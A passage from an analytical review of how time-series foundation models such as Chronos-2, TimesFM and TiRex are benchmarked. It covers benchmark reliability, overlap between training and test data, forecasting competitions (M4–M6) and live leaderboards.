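| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% | 66.6% | 28.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 63.9% | 29.8% |
| PatchTST, trained per task | 45.9% | 30.1% | 41.3% | 18.4% |
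| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Chronos-2 leads on all four measures, and its quantile error is about 8% below TiRex's. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 differ by less than 1%, and their order reverses on the last measure.

Shchur and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random with replacement 1,000 times, recalculating the comparisons between pairs of models each time, to see which gaps might be due to chance. The resulting 95% confidence intervals show a significant lead for Chronos-2 over the other models. The intervals for TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 overlap heavily, so either could be second on a slightly different set of tasks. Giving every field of application equal weight barely changed the overall order.

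Amazon researchers led the work on both fev-bench and Chronos-2, but Chronos-2 also ranked first on TIME, which comes from a different group. Its MASE on TIME was 0.662 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, compared with 0.669 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.683 for TiRex. The lead over TimesFM-2.5 is only 1%, and the results table has no confidence intervals.

Newer models have since changed both leaderboards. In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked its own model sixth of 29 on fev-bench, behind TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0. On TIME, three sizes of Toto 2.0 took the top three places on every metric, according to *Toto 2.0* (2026), the developer's own report. The largest model scored 0.532 on CRPS, which evaluates whole predicted distributions and where lower is better. That is about 4% below the 0.556 that TIME's creators had measured for Chronos-2.

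Chronos-2's average CRPS rank worsened from 2.32 among the original 12 models to 4.03 in the new comparison. Stronger competing models can cause this drop even if Chronos-2's forecasts stayed the same.

### What 98 tasks can detect

A larger suite helps because a model can pass the sign test, which counts how many tasks each of two models wins, with a smaller share of wins. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires 12 wins on 14 datasets (86%) and 60 wins on 98 independent tasks (61%). One-sided tests at the same level require 11 and 58 wins.

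The larger suite can therefore detect smaller advantages:

| True share of tasks the better model wins | Chance of detecting it with 14 tasks | With 98 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 44% |
| 70% | 16% | 98% |

The 98 tasks are not independent, although the last column assumes they are. TIME's totals imply that 24 of its datasets appear at three horizons and 26 at one. If the same model always won all three horizons of a dataset, the 98 tasks would carry as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the threshold would rise from 60 wins to about 65. Some datasets also share a source, including five that record ocean currents from one Australian network at different time intervals.

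Other suites also draw many of their tasks from the same sources. According to *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026), GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from only 24 datasets. fev-bench avoids repeating a dataset at several horizons, but 15 of its tasks come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data and six from British COVID statistics. Its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the tasks are independent.

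Even 40 independent tasks would be a clear improvement on 14 datasets, four of which describe the same two electricity transformers. First place was also stable when TIME's creators divided the series by seven properties, such as the strength of the trend, which gave 28 rankings of the 12 models across both error measures. Chronos-2 came first or tied for first in 27 of them, and TimesFM-2.5 won the other. In Brigato and colleagues' study, by contrast, switching the metric or the treatment of seeds was enough to change the leader.

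Rankings below the top were less stable. The first version of Toto ranked third by MASE on series whose statistical properties change over time, and sixth on those whose properties stay constant.

### The claim that more data do not help

Ma, Shi and colleagues write that, with a suitable setup, almost any of eight tested networks can rank first on an averaged metric, even on large collections such as TFB and GIFT-Eval. They conclude that larger datasets alone would not resolve saturation.

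The extension to TFB and GIFT-Eval is best treated as an inference, because they ran no experiment to show it. They cite only Brigato and colleagues, whose five-model preprint used 14 datasets and neither of those suites. The eight-model journal version reports training about 5,000 networks in its hyperparameter searches, which roughly matches 40 tries for each model on each of 14 datasets (4,480 in total). The same search on all of GIFT-Eval's tasks would take about 31,000 networks.

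Unequal tuning is a bias, so it doesn't average out over tasks, and adding tasks can make a wrong conclusion look better supported. Suppose two models are equally good, but better settings give one of them an average advantage of 1%, and the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5%. With 14 independent tasks, the favoured model would come out significantly better in a standard test about 11% of the time. With 98 tasks, this would happen about 51% of the time.

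A faulty setup can have a much larger effect. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on a suite with 73 new datasets. By MASE on single-series tasks, the foundation model Sundial won only 3% of its comparisons, while the seasonal naive forecast won 30%. But on both TIME and fev-bench, Sundial's MASE was about 24% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. The tasks differ, but such a reversal looks more like a fault in how one team ran the model than like chance in the choice of datasets, and running more tasks with the same code would not fix such a fault.

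An average over many fields can also hide which model suits a particular use. Sundial ranks ninth of 12 on TIME by MASE, but it has the lowest error on chlorophyll readings taken every 15 minutes in Australian coastal waters. TimesFM-2.5, which ranks second overall, is among the weaker models on those readings.

A suite's rankings also depend on how it averages results. TIME's main ranking weights every task equally, but its analysis by properties weights every series equally. Three datasets of processor use in Microsoft's cloud make up 3% of the tasks but about 70% of the 6,625 series. TIME reports that the choice of average significantly affected the rankings and leaves open which is more appropriate.

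A suite's designers also choose whether to include tasks with covariates, which are inputs other than the past values of the series being forecast. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with covariates that change over time, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.0% when it used them and 40.9% when it ignored them. By a rough calculation, this difference accounts for about half of its overall lead over TiRex, which can't use covariates. GIFT-Eval and TIME have no such tasks. The advantage matters only to users who have this kind of data, such as a retailer who knows next month's promotions.

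The evidence on saturation is mixed. TIME reports that progress on GIFT-Eval has visibly slowed, which fits Ma and colleagues' view. But on TIME's own data, newer versions of the same models were clearly better than older ones. MASE fell by 15% from TimesFM 1.0 to 2.5, by 15% from the first Moirai to the second, and by 10% from Chronos-Bolt to Chronos-2. A suite with new data can therefore still separate generations of foundation models. No one has yet retuned the eight networks in Brigato and colleagues' study on such a suite, so we don't know whether it could separate them.

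### The argument from the length of history

Ma and colleagues also doubt on theoretical grounds that more data will help. They argue that the error from learning on a record of length T shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. They add that some fields have very little data. In TFB, the traffic and electricity datasets each total nearly 200,000 time steps, but four of the ten fields, including stocks and health, have no more than 2,500.

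Their introduction presents 1/√T as a *lower* bound on the error: no design could do better. Their appendix, however, derives an upper bound. With probability 1 − δ, it states:

expected error ≤ average training error + 2ℜ + M √(log(a/δ′) / 2m)

Here M is the largest possible error, and ℜ measures how easily the chosen family of models can fit random noise. The record has T = m · a steps, where a is large enough that events a steps apart are nearly independent. The record therefore counts as only about m independent observations, and δ′ is δ after a small correction for the remaining dependence. If dependence fades exponentially, a needs to grow only with the logarithm of T, so the last term shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T.

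This gives an upper bound on the error but no lower bound. The upper bound is also loose. For a year of hourly data, with *a* set to one week and δ′ to 0.05, its last term alone is 0.28 times the largest possible error.

In simple cases, the extra error falls faster than 1/√T. Suppose a model has to learn only the average of independent values with a variance of 1. Its estimate from T values is typically off by 1/√T, which adds only 1/T to the mean squared error of its forecasts. Quadrupling the history cuts this added error to a quarter, whereas the 1/√T rate would only halve it.

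The theorem also assumes that the process settles into a stable pattern and that the training data come from that process. It does not cover what a foundation model can learn from other series. It also does not apply to rankings, since two models trained on the same short record can still differ greatly.

Even without the theorem, a longer record is more useful than extra series from the same months. Because long records are scarce, Ma and colleagues argue for models with built-in knowledge of one field, such as the physical laws of a power grid. That recommendation doesn't depend on a strict lower bound either.

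### Models that need no tuning on each dataset

Zero-shot testing removes the most obvious source of unequal tuning. The experimenter applies one trained model to every task, so nobody can tune its learning rate for a particular dataset such as ETTh1. This is an advantage over comparisons in which researchers tuned their own network but copied the settings for its rivals.

Larger benchmarks still leave some choices open, such as how much history a model receives. TimesFM-2.5 received up to 4,096 past steps on TIME and up to 16,000 on fev-bench, while *TabPFN-3.5* used up to 32,768. Developers also tune their models before release, and public test data let them check how the tuning affects their leaderboard results. fev-bench offers a subset of 20 tasks for model development, chosen to give nearly the same ranking as the full suite. Anyone who repeatedly uses that subset to choose between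 designs is tuning on a fifth of the tasks in the final test.

Comparisons between foundation models and older methods can still be unequal. To save computing time, Shchur and colleagues limited the statistical models to the last 1,000 steps and to cycles of at most 200 steps. A daily cycle in five-minute data has 288 steps, so the statistical models could not use it. The statistical ensemble also exceeded a six-hour limit on four tasks, and on those it received the score of the seasonal naive forecast. These restrictions make it harder to tell how much a more careful statistical baseline would reduce the foundation models' lead.

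Goktas and colleagues tried to make this comparison fairer by using the same automatic procedure to tune every model that has hyperparameters. Foundation models still led, with TiRex first on single-series and multi-channel tasks and Chronos-2 first on tasks with covariates. N-HiTS, the best of the networks trained on each task, ranked 22nd of 53 on single-series tasks. On those same tasks, N-BEATS, which papers on recent top-ranked models usually leave out, won 53% of its comparisons by MAE, against 44% for iTransformer.

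### Test series in the training data

A zero-shot score is meaningful only if the series are new to the model. Benchmarks and training collections often draw on the same public archives, so overlap is common. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced which datasets foundation model developers had used. Of 401 datasets across 22 models, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

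The overlap is direct if the model trained on the test series itself, and indirect if it trained on a closely related series, such as readings from a neighbouring weather station on the same days.

A model's training data can overlap with the test data of one benchmark but not another. Goktas and colleagues state that all the foundation models assessed on GIFT-Eval except Moirai 2.0 had test data in their training collections. On fev-bench, however, Moirai 2.0 has the most reported overlap, at 28% of tasks, compared with 10% for TimesFM-2.5, 1% for TiRex and none for Chronos-2.

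Estimates of the effect on scores vary widely. In one benchmark that Meyer and colleagues examined, three test datasets had been part of the training data of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM. They report that this led to an MSE "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without such overlap. No error can be 184% lower, so the figures probably mean that the other models' errors were 47% to 184% higher. On datasets without overlap, the best foundation model's advantage was between 0.3% and 14%. Overlap may not explain the whole difference, since the two groups of datasets may also differ in how well they suit foundation models.

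Retraining gives stronger evidence because it changes the training data directly. GIFT-Eval retrained the first Moirai without the benchmark's training data. The original scored better than the retrained version on most of the affected datasets, and its advantage was larger at longer horizons. To measure indirect overlap, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer with and without correlated series from the same period, and its error changed by about 12% on average.

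Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect in an already released model. They compared two groups of American rain gauges over the same years, one whose records were in the published training files of Chronos and one whose records were not. They matched 299 test windows from the first group with the files day by day. Each window had 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast.

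Chronos forecast the gauges in its training files slightly worse than those outside them, whereas memorisation should have made it forecast them better. Five models from other developers, whose published training lists contain neither group, showed the same pattern, so the gauges in Chronos's files seem to have been harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that any advantage from having seen a gauge was below about 5% to 6% of the model's training loss. For one model size, they calculate that a gap of about 5% corresponds to assigning 10% more probability to the rainfall that actually occurred.

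They had to use the training loss because MASE hardly depended on the model. About 73% of the days were dry, so the model's median forecast was usually zero. Forecasting zero every day gave the same average MASE as Chronos, 0.6398.

To find out when memorisation begins, Yang and colleagues then added copies of rainfall windows to the training data and continued training several models. The results differed greatly:

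| Model | Exposures before exact copies became detectable |
|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 to 10 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 9 to 10 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small version | None detected up to 320 |

Chronos's original training used each day of a rain record about once and almost never included the exact windows used in the test, which explains why the measured advantage was small. TimesFM also improved on windows when its training data contained only near-copies of them or mixtures of them with other series, so indirect overlap is a greater concern for that model.

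The rainfall result may not hold for electricity or traffic, which have more regular patterns. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, and the lower limit of 5% to 6% depends partly on the observed difference being in the opposite direction. Even a 2% advantage would matter on a leaderboard where second and third place are less than 1% apart.

### Keeping overlap out of a leaderboard

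fev-bench requires developers to report any overlap. It discards the affected scores and replaces them with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. This removes the reward for training on test data but affects the ranking in its own way. Moirai 2.0 receives Chronos-Bolt's score on 28 tasks, which helps to explain why their win rates are almost the same, at 67.4% and 67.0%.

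The rule may also affect which model ranks second. If TimesFM-2.5 were as far ahead of Chronos-Bolt on its ten replaced tasks as on the other 90, its skill score would rise from 42.2% to about 42.6%, level with TiRex. Shchur and colleagues checked the rule by leaving out Moirai 2.0 and dropping the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap. The order of the remaining models didn't change.

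TIME instead uses datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. This makes direct overlap less likely, though some of its data are older and already public. Its electricity prices come from the same five-market collection that fev-bench uses. Future models can train on any dataset once it is public, so TIME, too, will increasingly depend on honest reporting.

New data may also be easier or harder to forecast than old data. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos forecast rainfall from after its release better than earlier rainfall, and the difference was about twice as large as the gap between their two groups of gauges. A model's score can therefore change between an old benchmark and a new one even without memorisation.

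### Hyndman's advice

In August 2026, the statistician Rob Hyndman answered a journalist's questions about time series foundation models. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026), he accepts that they have changed how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can replace many separately fitted ones. But he does not think they have been shown to make forecasts more accurate in general.

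Hyndman advises buyers to ask first about the statistical baseline: which methods the developer used, how they were tuned, and whether they had advantages such as combining several forecasts. These details matter for interpreting fev-bench's results. All of its pretrained models beat the best statistical method, but that method was subject to the limits on history and cycle length described above.

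The next step is to test the models on the organisation's own data by forecasting from successive past dates, using only what was known at each date. Hyndman warns against relying on leaderboards for this, including public ones, because of overlap and because an overall score can hide poor results on the kind of series a business needs to forecast.

Organisations should also weigh accuracy against computing cost, speed, dependence on a supplier and how easily staff can explain the forecasts. Hyndman regards statistical models as cheap and fast, but not all of them are. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 needed 0.8 seconds per 100 series on a GPU, while automatic exponential smoothing took 3.5 seconds on CPUs and the statistical ensemble took 147.

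Testing on private data that have never left the organisation prevents direct overlap but not indirect overlap. The same lockdowns affected a shop's sales in 2020 and many public series, so a model trained on those series may have learned the timing of the collapse and recovery. Hyndman therefore cautions that comparisons on historical data, even data a model has never seen, are not a great guide to its accuracy on future data.

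## Competitions and applied forecasting as outside checks

In benchmark papers, researchers usually run their rivals' models themselves, on test data that anyone can download. In a forecasting competition, entrants tune their own methods, and the organisers either withhold the test data or collect them after the forecasts are submitted. This removes two weaknesses of published comparisons: carelessly tuned rival models and the reuse of a known test set.

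In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart in two stages (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). They first forecast 28 hidden days and saw their scores on a public leaderboard. On 1 June, the organisers released the sales for those days, and entrants forecast the next 28 days without a leaderboard. Each team could submit only one set of forecasts for the final ranking.

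Contests also have limits. Teams differ in skill and effort, and 2,939 of the 5,507 M5 teams submitted nothing in the final phase. Winning entries are often averages of many models, so it is hard to credit a win to one architecture. Most contests cover a single field over a short period.

### M4 and M5

The M4 competition of 2018 was broader than most, with 100,000 series from many fields. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the average forecast of three simple statistical methods. The organisers' paper, *The M4 Competition*, reports that the winner combined a recurrent neural network with exponential smoothing and had an error almost 10% lower than that average forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts.

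In M5, machine learning methods won without being combined with statistical ones. The table compares the errors of four leading teams with those of the organisers' best benchmark, which fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts.

| Place | Method | Overall gain over benchmark | Error on total sales | Error on single products in single stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
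| 1 | Average of boosted-tree models | **22.4%** | 0.199 | 0.884 |
| 2 | Boosted trees, adjusted with N-BEATS | 21.3% | **0.186** | 0.907 |
| 3 | Average of 43 recurrent networks | 20.2% | 0.236 | **0.875** |
| 8 | Not described | 18.5% | 0.279 | 0.878 |

Boosted trees are sequences of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained 220 such models and averaged six of them for each series.

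The scoring rule strongly affected the teams' ranking. M5 had 12 levels of aggregation, from the company's total sales down to 30,490 combinations of product and store, and each level counted for a twelfth of the score. The single series for total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 series at the bottom level combined. That series accounted for about a quarter of the winner's lead over the eighth-placed team. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the teams on every series separately, the eighth-placed team was significantly better than four of the five prizewinners.

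The margin over exponential smoothing also overstates the advantage of the winning algorithms, because the winners used prices, promotions and holidays and the benchmark did not. In the organisers' tests, adding such outside information made one version of exponential smoothing 6% more accurate and another statistical method 13% more accurate. The top 50 teams' lead over the benchmark was also uneven, averaging 40% on total sales but only about 3% at the three most detailed levels.

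Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark, but 672 would have if every team had chosen its best submission. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that teams chose worse submissions because their validation scores were misleading, a problem that Lu and colleagues also found on the smaller standard datasets.

### M6 and two trading contests

The M6 competition tested forecasts of 100 shares and investment funds in real time, in 12 rounds from March 2022. For each asset, teams gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would fall in the lowest fifth of all 100, the second fifth, and so on. The error for one asset was:

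RPS = (1/5) Σ (Qⱼ − Fⱼ)²

Here Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the return falls in the lowest j fifths, and Qⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. A naive forecast that gives each fifth a 20% probability has an average error of 0.16.

According to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), 38 of the 163 teams that took part from the first round beat the naive forecast. Eleven teams beat both this forecast and a portfolio that held all the assets equally, and their forecasts were at most 2.2% better than the naive one. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, forecasting and investment scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. This supports Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto's point that accuracy and usefulness can differ.

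Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts in every round, and 39 never updated their first entry. All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated theirs every time, although across all teams the number of updates had little to do with performance. Averaging also helped, as the mean forecast of all 138 teams beat the naive forecast even though most of the teams did not.

Ma and colleagues cite M6 and two Kaggle contests as evidence that general-purpose forecasters don't win in practice. Of the nine best M6 forecasting teams, four used statistical methods, three used machine learning, one relied on judgement and one did not specify its method. Optiver's contest on stock prices near the market close drew 3,225 teams, and the winner combined hand-made input features with boosted trees, a recurrent network and transformers. Jane Street's contest on trading decisions drew 4,085 teams,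 and the winner used an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input), a fully connected network and boosted trees.

Ma and colleagues list no scores for the Kaggle contests, so it is unclear how far ahead the winners finished or whether anyone entered a model such as PatchTST. The timing also weakens their case, because only one of the three contests, Optiver's in late 2023, was late enough for entrants to use PatchTST from the start. Jane Street's contest opened in November 2020, shortly before *Informer* appeared, and M6 began months before PatchTST was published.

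The list also leaves out M5, where general-purpose networks did well. The second-placed team used N-BEATS to correct the trend in its forecasts, and the third-placed team used recurrent networks modeled on DeepAR.

### Leaderboards for forecasts of the future

Foundation models have made such contests more valuable, because no model can have trained on data that do not exist yet. But developers may have to wait months for the results, as Shchur and colleagues note.

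*TS-Arena* (2025) runs a continuous live forecasting contest on 186 energy series, including electricity prices, demand and generation. In each round, participants receive the latest 1,000 values and must upload their forecasts before the next value arrives, which gives them at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the series. The organisers reconstructed the published 2025 ranking by running the models on that year's data afterwards, entering each model only from its release date.

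The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its rounds:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Chronos-2 came first with a rating of 1,289, ahead of TiRex with 1,270 and the best simple baseline, the seasonal naive forecast, with 922. These ratings imply that Chronos-2 should beat the seasonal naive forecast in about 89% of rounds but should beat TiRex in only 53%. The confidence intervals of the leading models overlap, and they may be too narrow because the organisers calculated them by replaying the same rounds in random order. This measures how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds, not how much it would change in another year.

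Foundation models also lead on other kinds of data. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts of activity in 400 software projects on GitHub. In an early snapshot from February 2026, four foundation models took the top four places, with TimesFM first on three of four measures. Relative to a forecast of zero, TimesFM had a median MASE of 0.61, while the seasonal naive forecast had 1.27 and all the statistical models did worse still. But by CRPS, which scores the whole predicted distribution, even TimesFM had a median of 1.06, slightly worse than always forecasting zero. This suggests many of the series are mostly zeros, and a lead on such data may not carry over to electricity or sales.

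The ranking of foundation models is much less settled than their lead over simple methods. *LiveHouse-TS* covers 17 datasets from weather to finance, but its first results use only the ten that were consistently available. In June 2026, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank among 12 methods on those ten datasets, 3.3, when measured by root mean squared error. By CRPS, Moirai 2.0 led with 2.3, and TimesFM-2.5 fell to 9.2, behind the classical method ARIMA. *LiveHouse-TS* attributes such reversals mainly to differences in how well models handle changing data.

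The scoring method could be another cause. When a method supplies only a single value, *LiveHouse-TS* scores it as if the method were certain of that value. If the software treated TimesFM-2.5's output this way, the model's CRPS would be poor even if its point forecasts were good. Changes in the weekly rankings add to the doubt. Over four weeks, mostly in July, first place by CRPS passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Moirai 2.0, the clear leader in June, did not rank first in any of those weeks.

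A small study from November 2026 shows how much future data a firm conclusion can require. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) forecast the carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic price zones, four days ahead. Before running any foundation model, Nicolaysen fixed and timestamped the analysis plan and calculated the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

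On data from 2025, Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, a new model from Mistral AI, had average percentage errors 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than those of a seasonal ARIMA model and boosted trees. On 14 forecasts for dates after Timestral's release, the advantage was similar, at 0.73 to 1.33 points, but the smallest detectable difference was 2.99 points, so Nicolaysen reports the result as "not determined". The 14 forecasts also overlap, because a new four-day forecast starts every day.

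The baselines in these tests are fairly weak. *TS-Arena* uses only naive methods and simple averages as baselines. In Nicolaysen's study, the foundation models received 341 days of history for each forecast, while the ARIMA model received 45. Neither test includes a model built for its field. Such models exist for carbon emissions, and some use weather forecasts and predict the output of each energy source separately. The live results therefore support replacing simple methods with foundation models, but not yet replacing specialised ones.

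### The case for field-specific models and model selection

Ma and colleagues argue that researchers in applied fields already build their own models rather than use general-purpose forecasters. They selected nine recent papers on finance, weather, health and traffic, and found that none used or adapted a general-purpose forecaster. The researchers instead built models from standard parts such as transformers and fully connected networks. Ma and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop models for single fields, or methods that choose a model for each task, instead of new general-purpose architectures.

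Nine hand-picked papers can't show how common this is. Five of them come from machine-learning conferences, so they are weak evidence of what specialists in health or traffic use. Some also address tasks unlike the standard benchmarks. One of the finance papers concerns the skill of fund managers, and the weather models forecast the state of the whole atmosphere, whereas the benchmark Weather dataset has 21 channels. A researcher with such a task might not use PatchTST even if it were the best possible model for the standard benchmarks.

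The contests support part of the argument. Knowledge of the field clearly mattered in M5, where all the winning teams used outside information such as prices or holidays. But the learning algorithm, boosted trees, was not specific to retail. It also featured in both trading contests, and Makridakis and colleagues note that it won earlier Kaggle contests on grocery sales and restaurant visits. A general-purpose algorithm can therefore win in several fields if it can take in the information that matters in each.

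Choosing a model for each task is the more ambitious proposal. One version trains a selector on a table of past results, with a row for each dataset and a column for each model. For a new dataset with features x, such as the strength of its seasonal pattern, the selector predicts the error êₘ(x) of every model m and picks the lowest:

m* = argmin êₘ(x)

In another version, a language model examines the data, proposes how to prepare them and picks a forecaster from a library.

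There is some evidence from M4 that a related approach works. The second-placed entry used boosted trees to decide how much weight to give each of eight forecasting methods in a combined forecast. Combining methods limits the damage from a wrong choice. Picking only one is riskier, as the M5 teams that failed to pick their own best submission found. A selector also reproduces faults in its training table. For example, if one model's errors are high because someone tuned it badly, the selector will learn to avoid that model.

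Ma and colleagues consider the argument that a general-purpose forecaster is a useful default when nobody has time to build a specialised model. They accept this for low-effort use, but expect automatic selection to be just as convenient and more accurate. Hyndman is sceptical of claims that foundation models are more accurate, but thinks they make forecasting easier for teams without statisticians. The live leaderboards support the argument for a general-purpose default, because the models beat simple methods there without training on the series being forecast. Nobody has yet tested whether an automatic selector would do better on the same leaderboards.

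Another reply is that larger models trained on more data may eventually learn the rules of every field. Ma and colleagues answer that the limited length of historical records prevents this, but their theorem does not establish such a limit. In *TS-Arena*, the rating rose only from 1,194 to 1,214 across four sizes of Chronos-Bolt, and the average error hardly changed. New versions made a larger difference. TimesFM 2.5, with 200 million parameters, was rated 1,240, while TimesFM 2.0, with 500 million, was rated 1,178. General-purpose forecasters are still improving, but on these energy series the gains have come more from better designs or training than from size.
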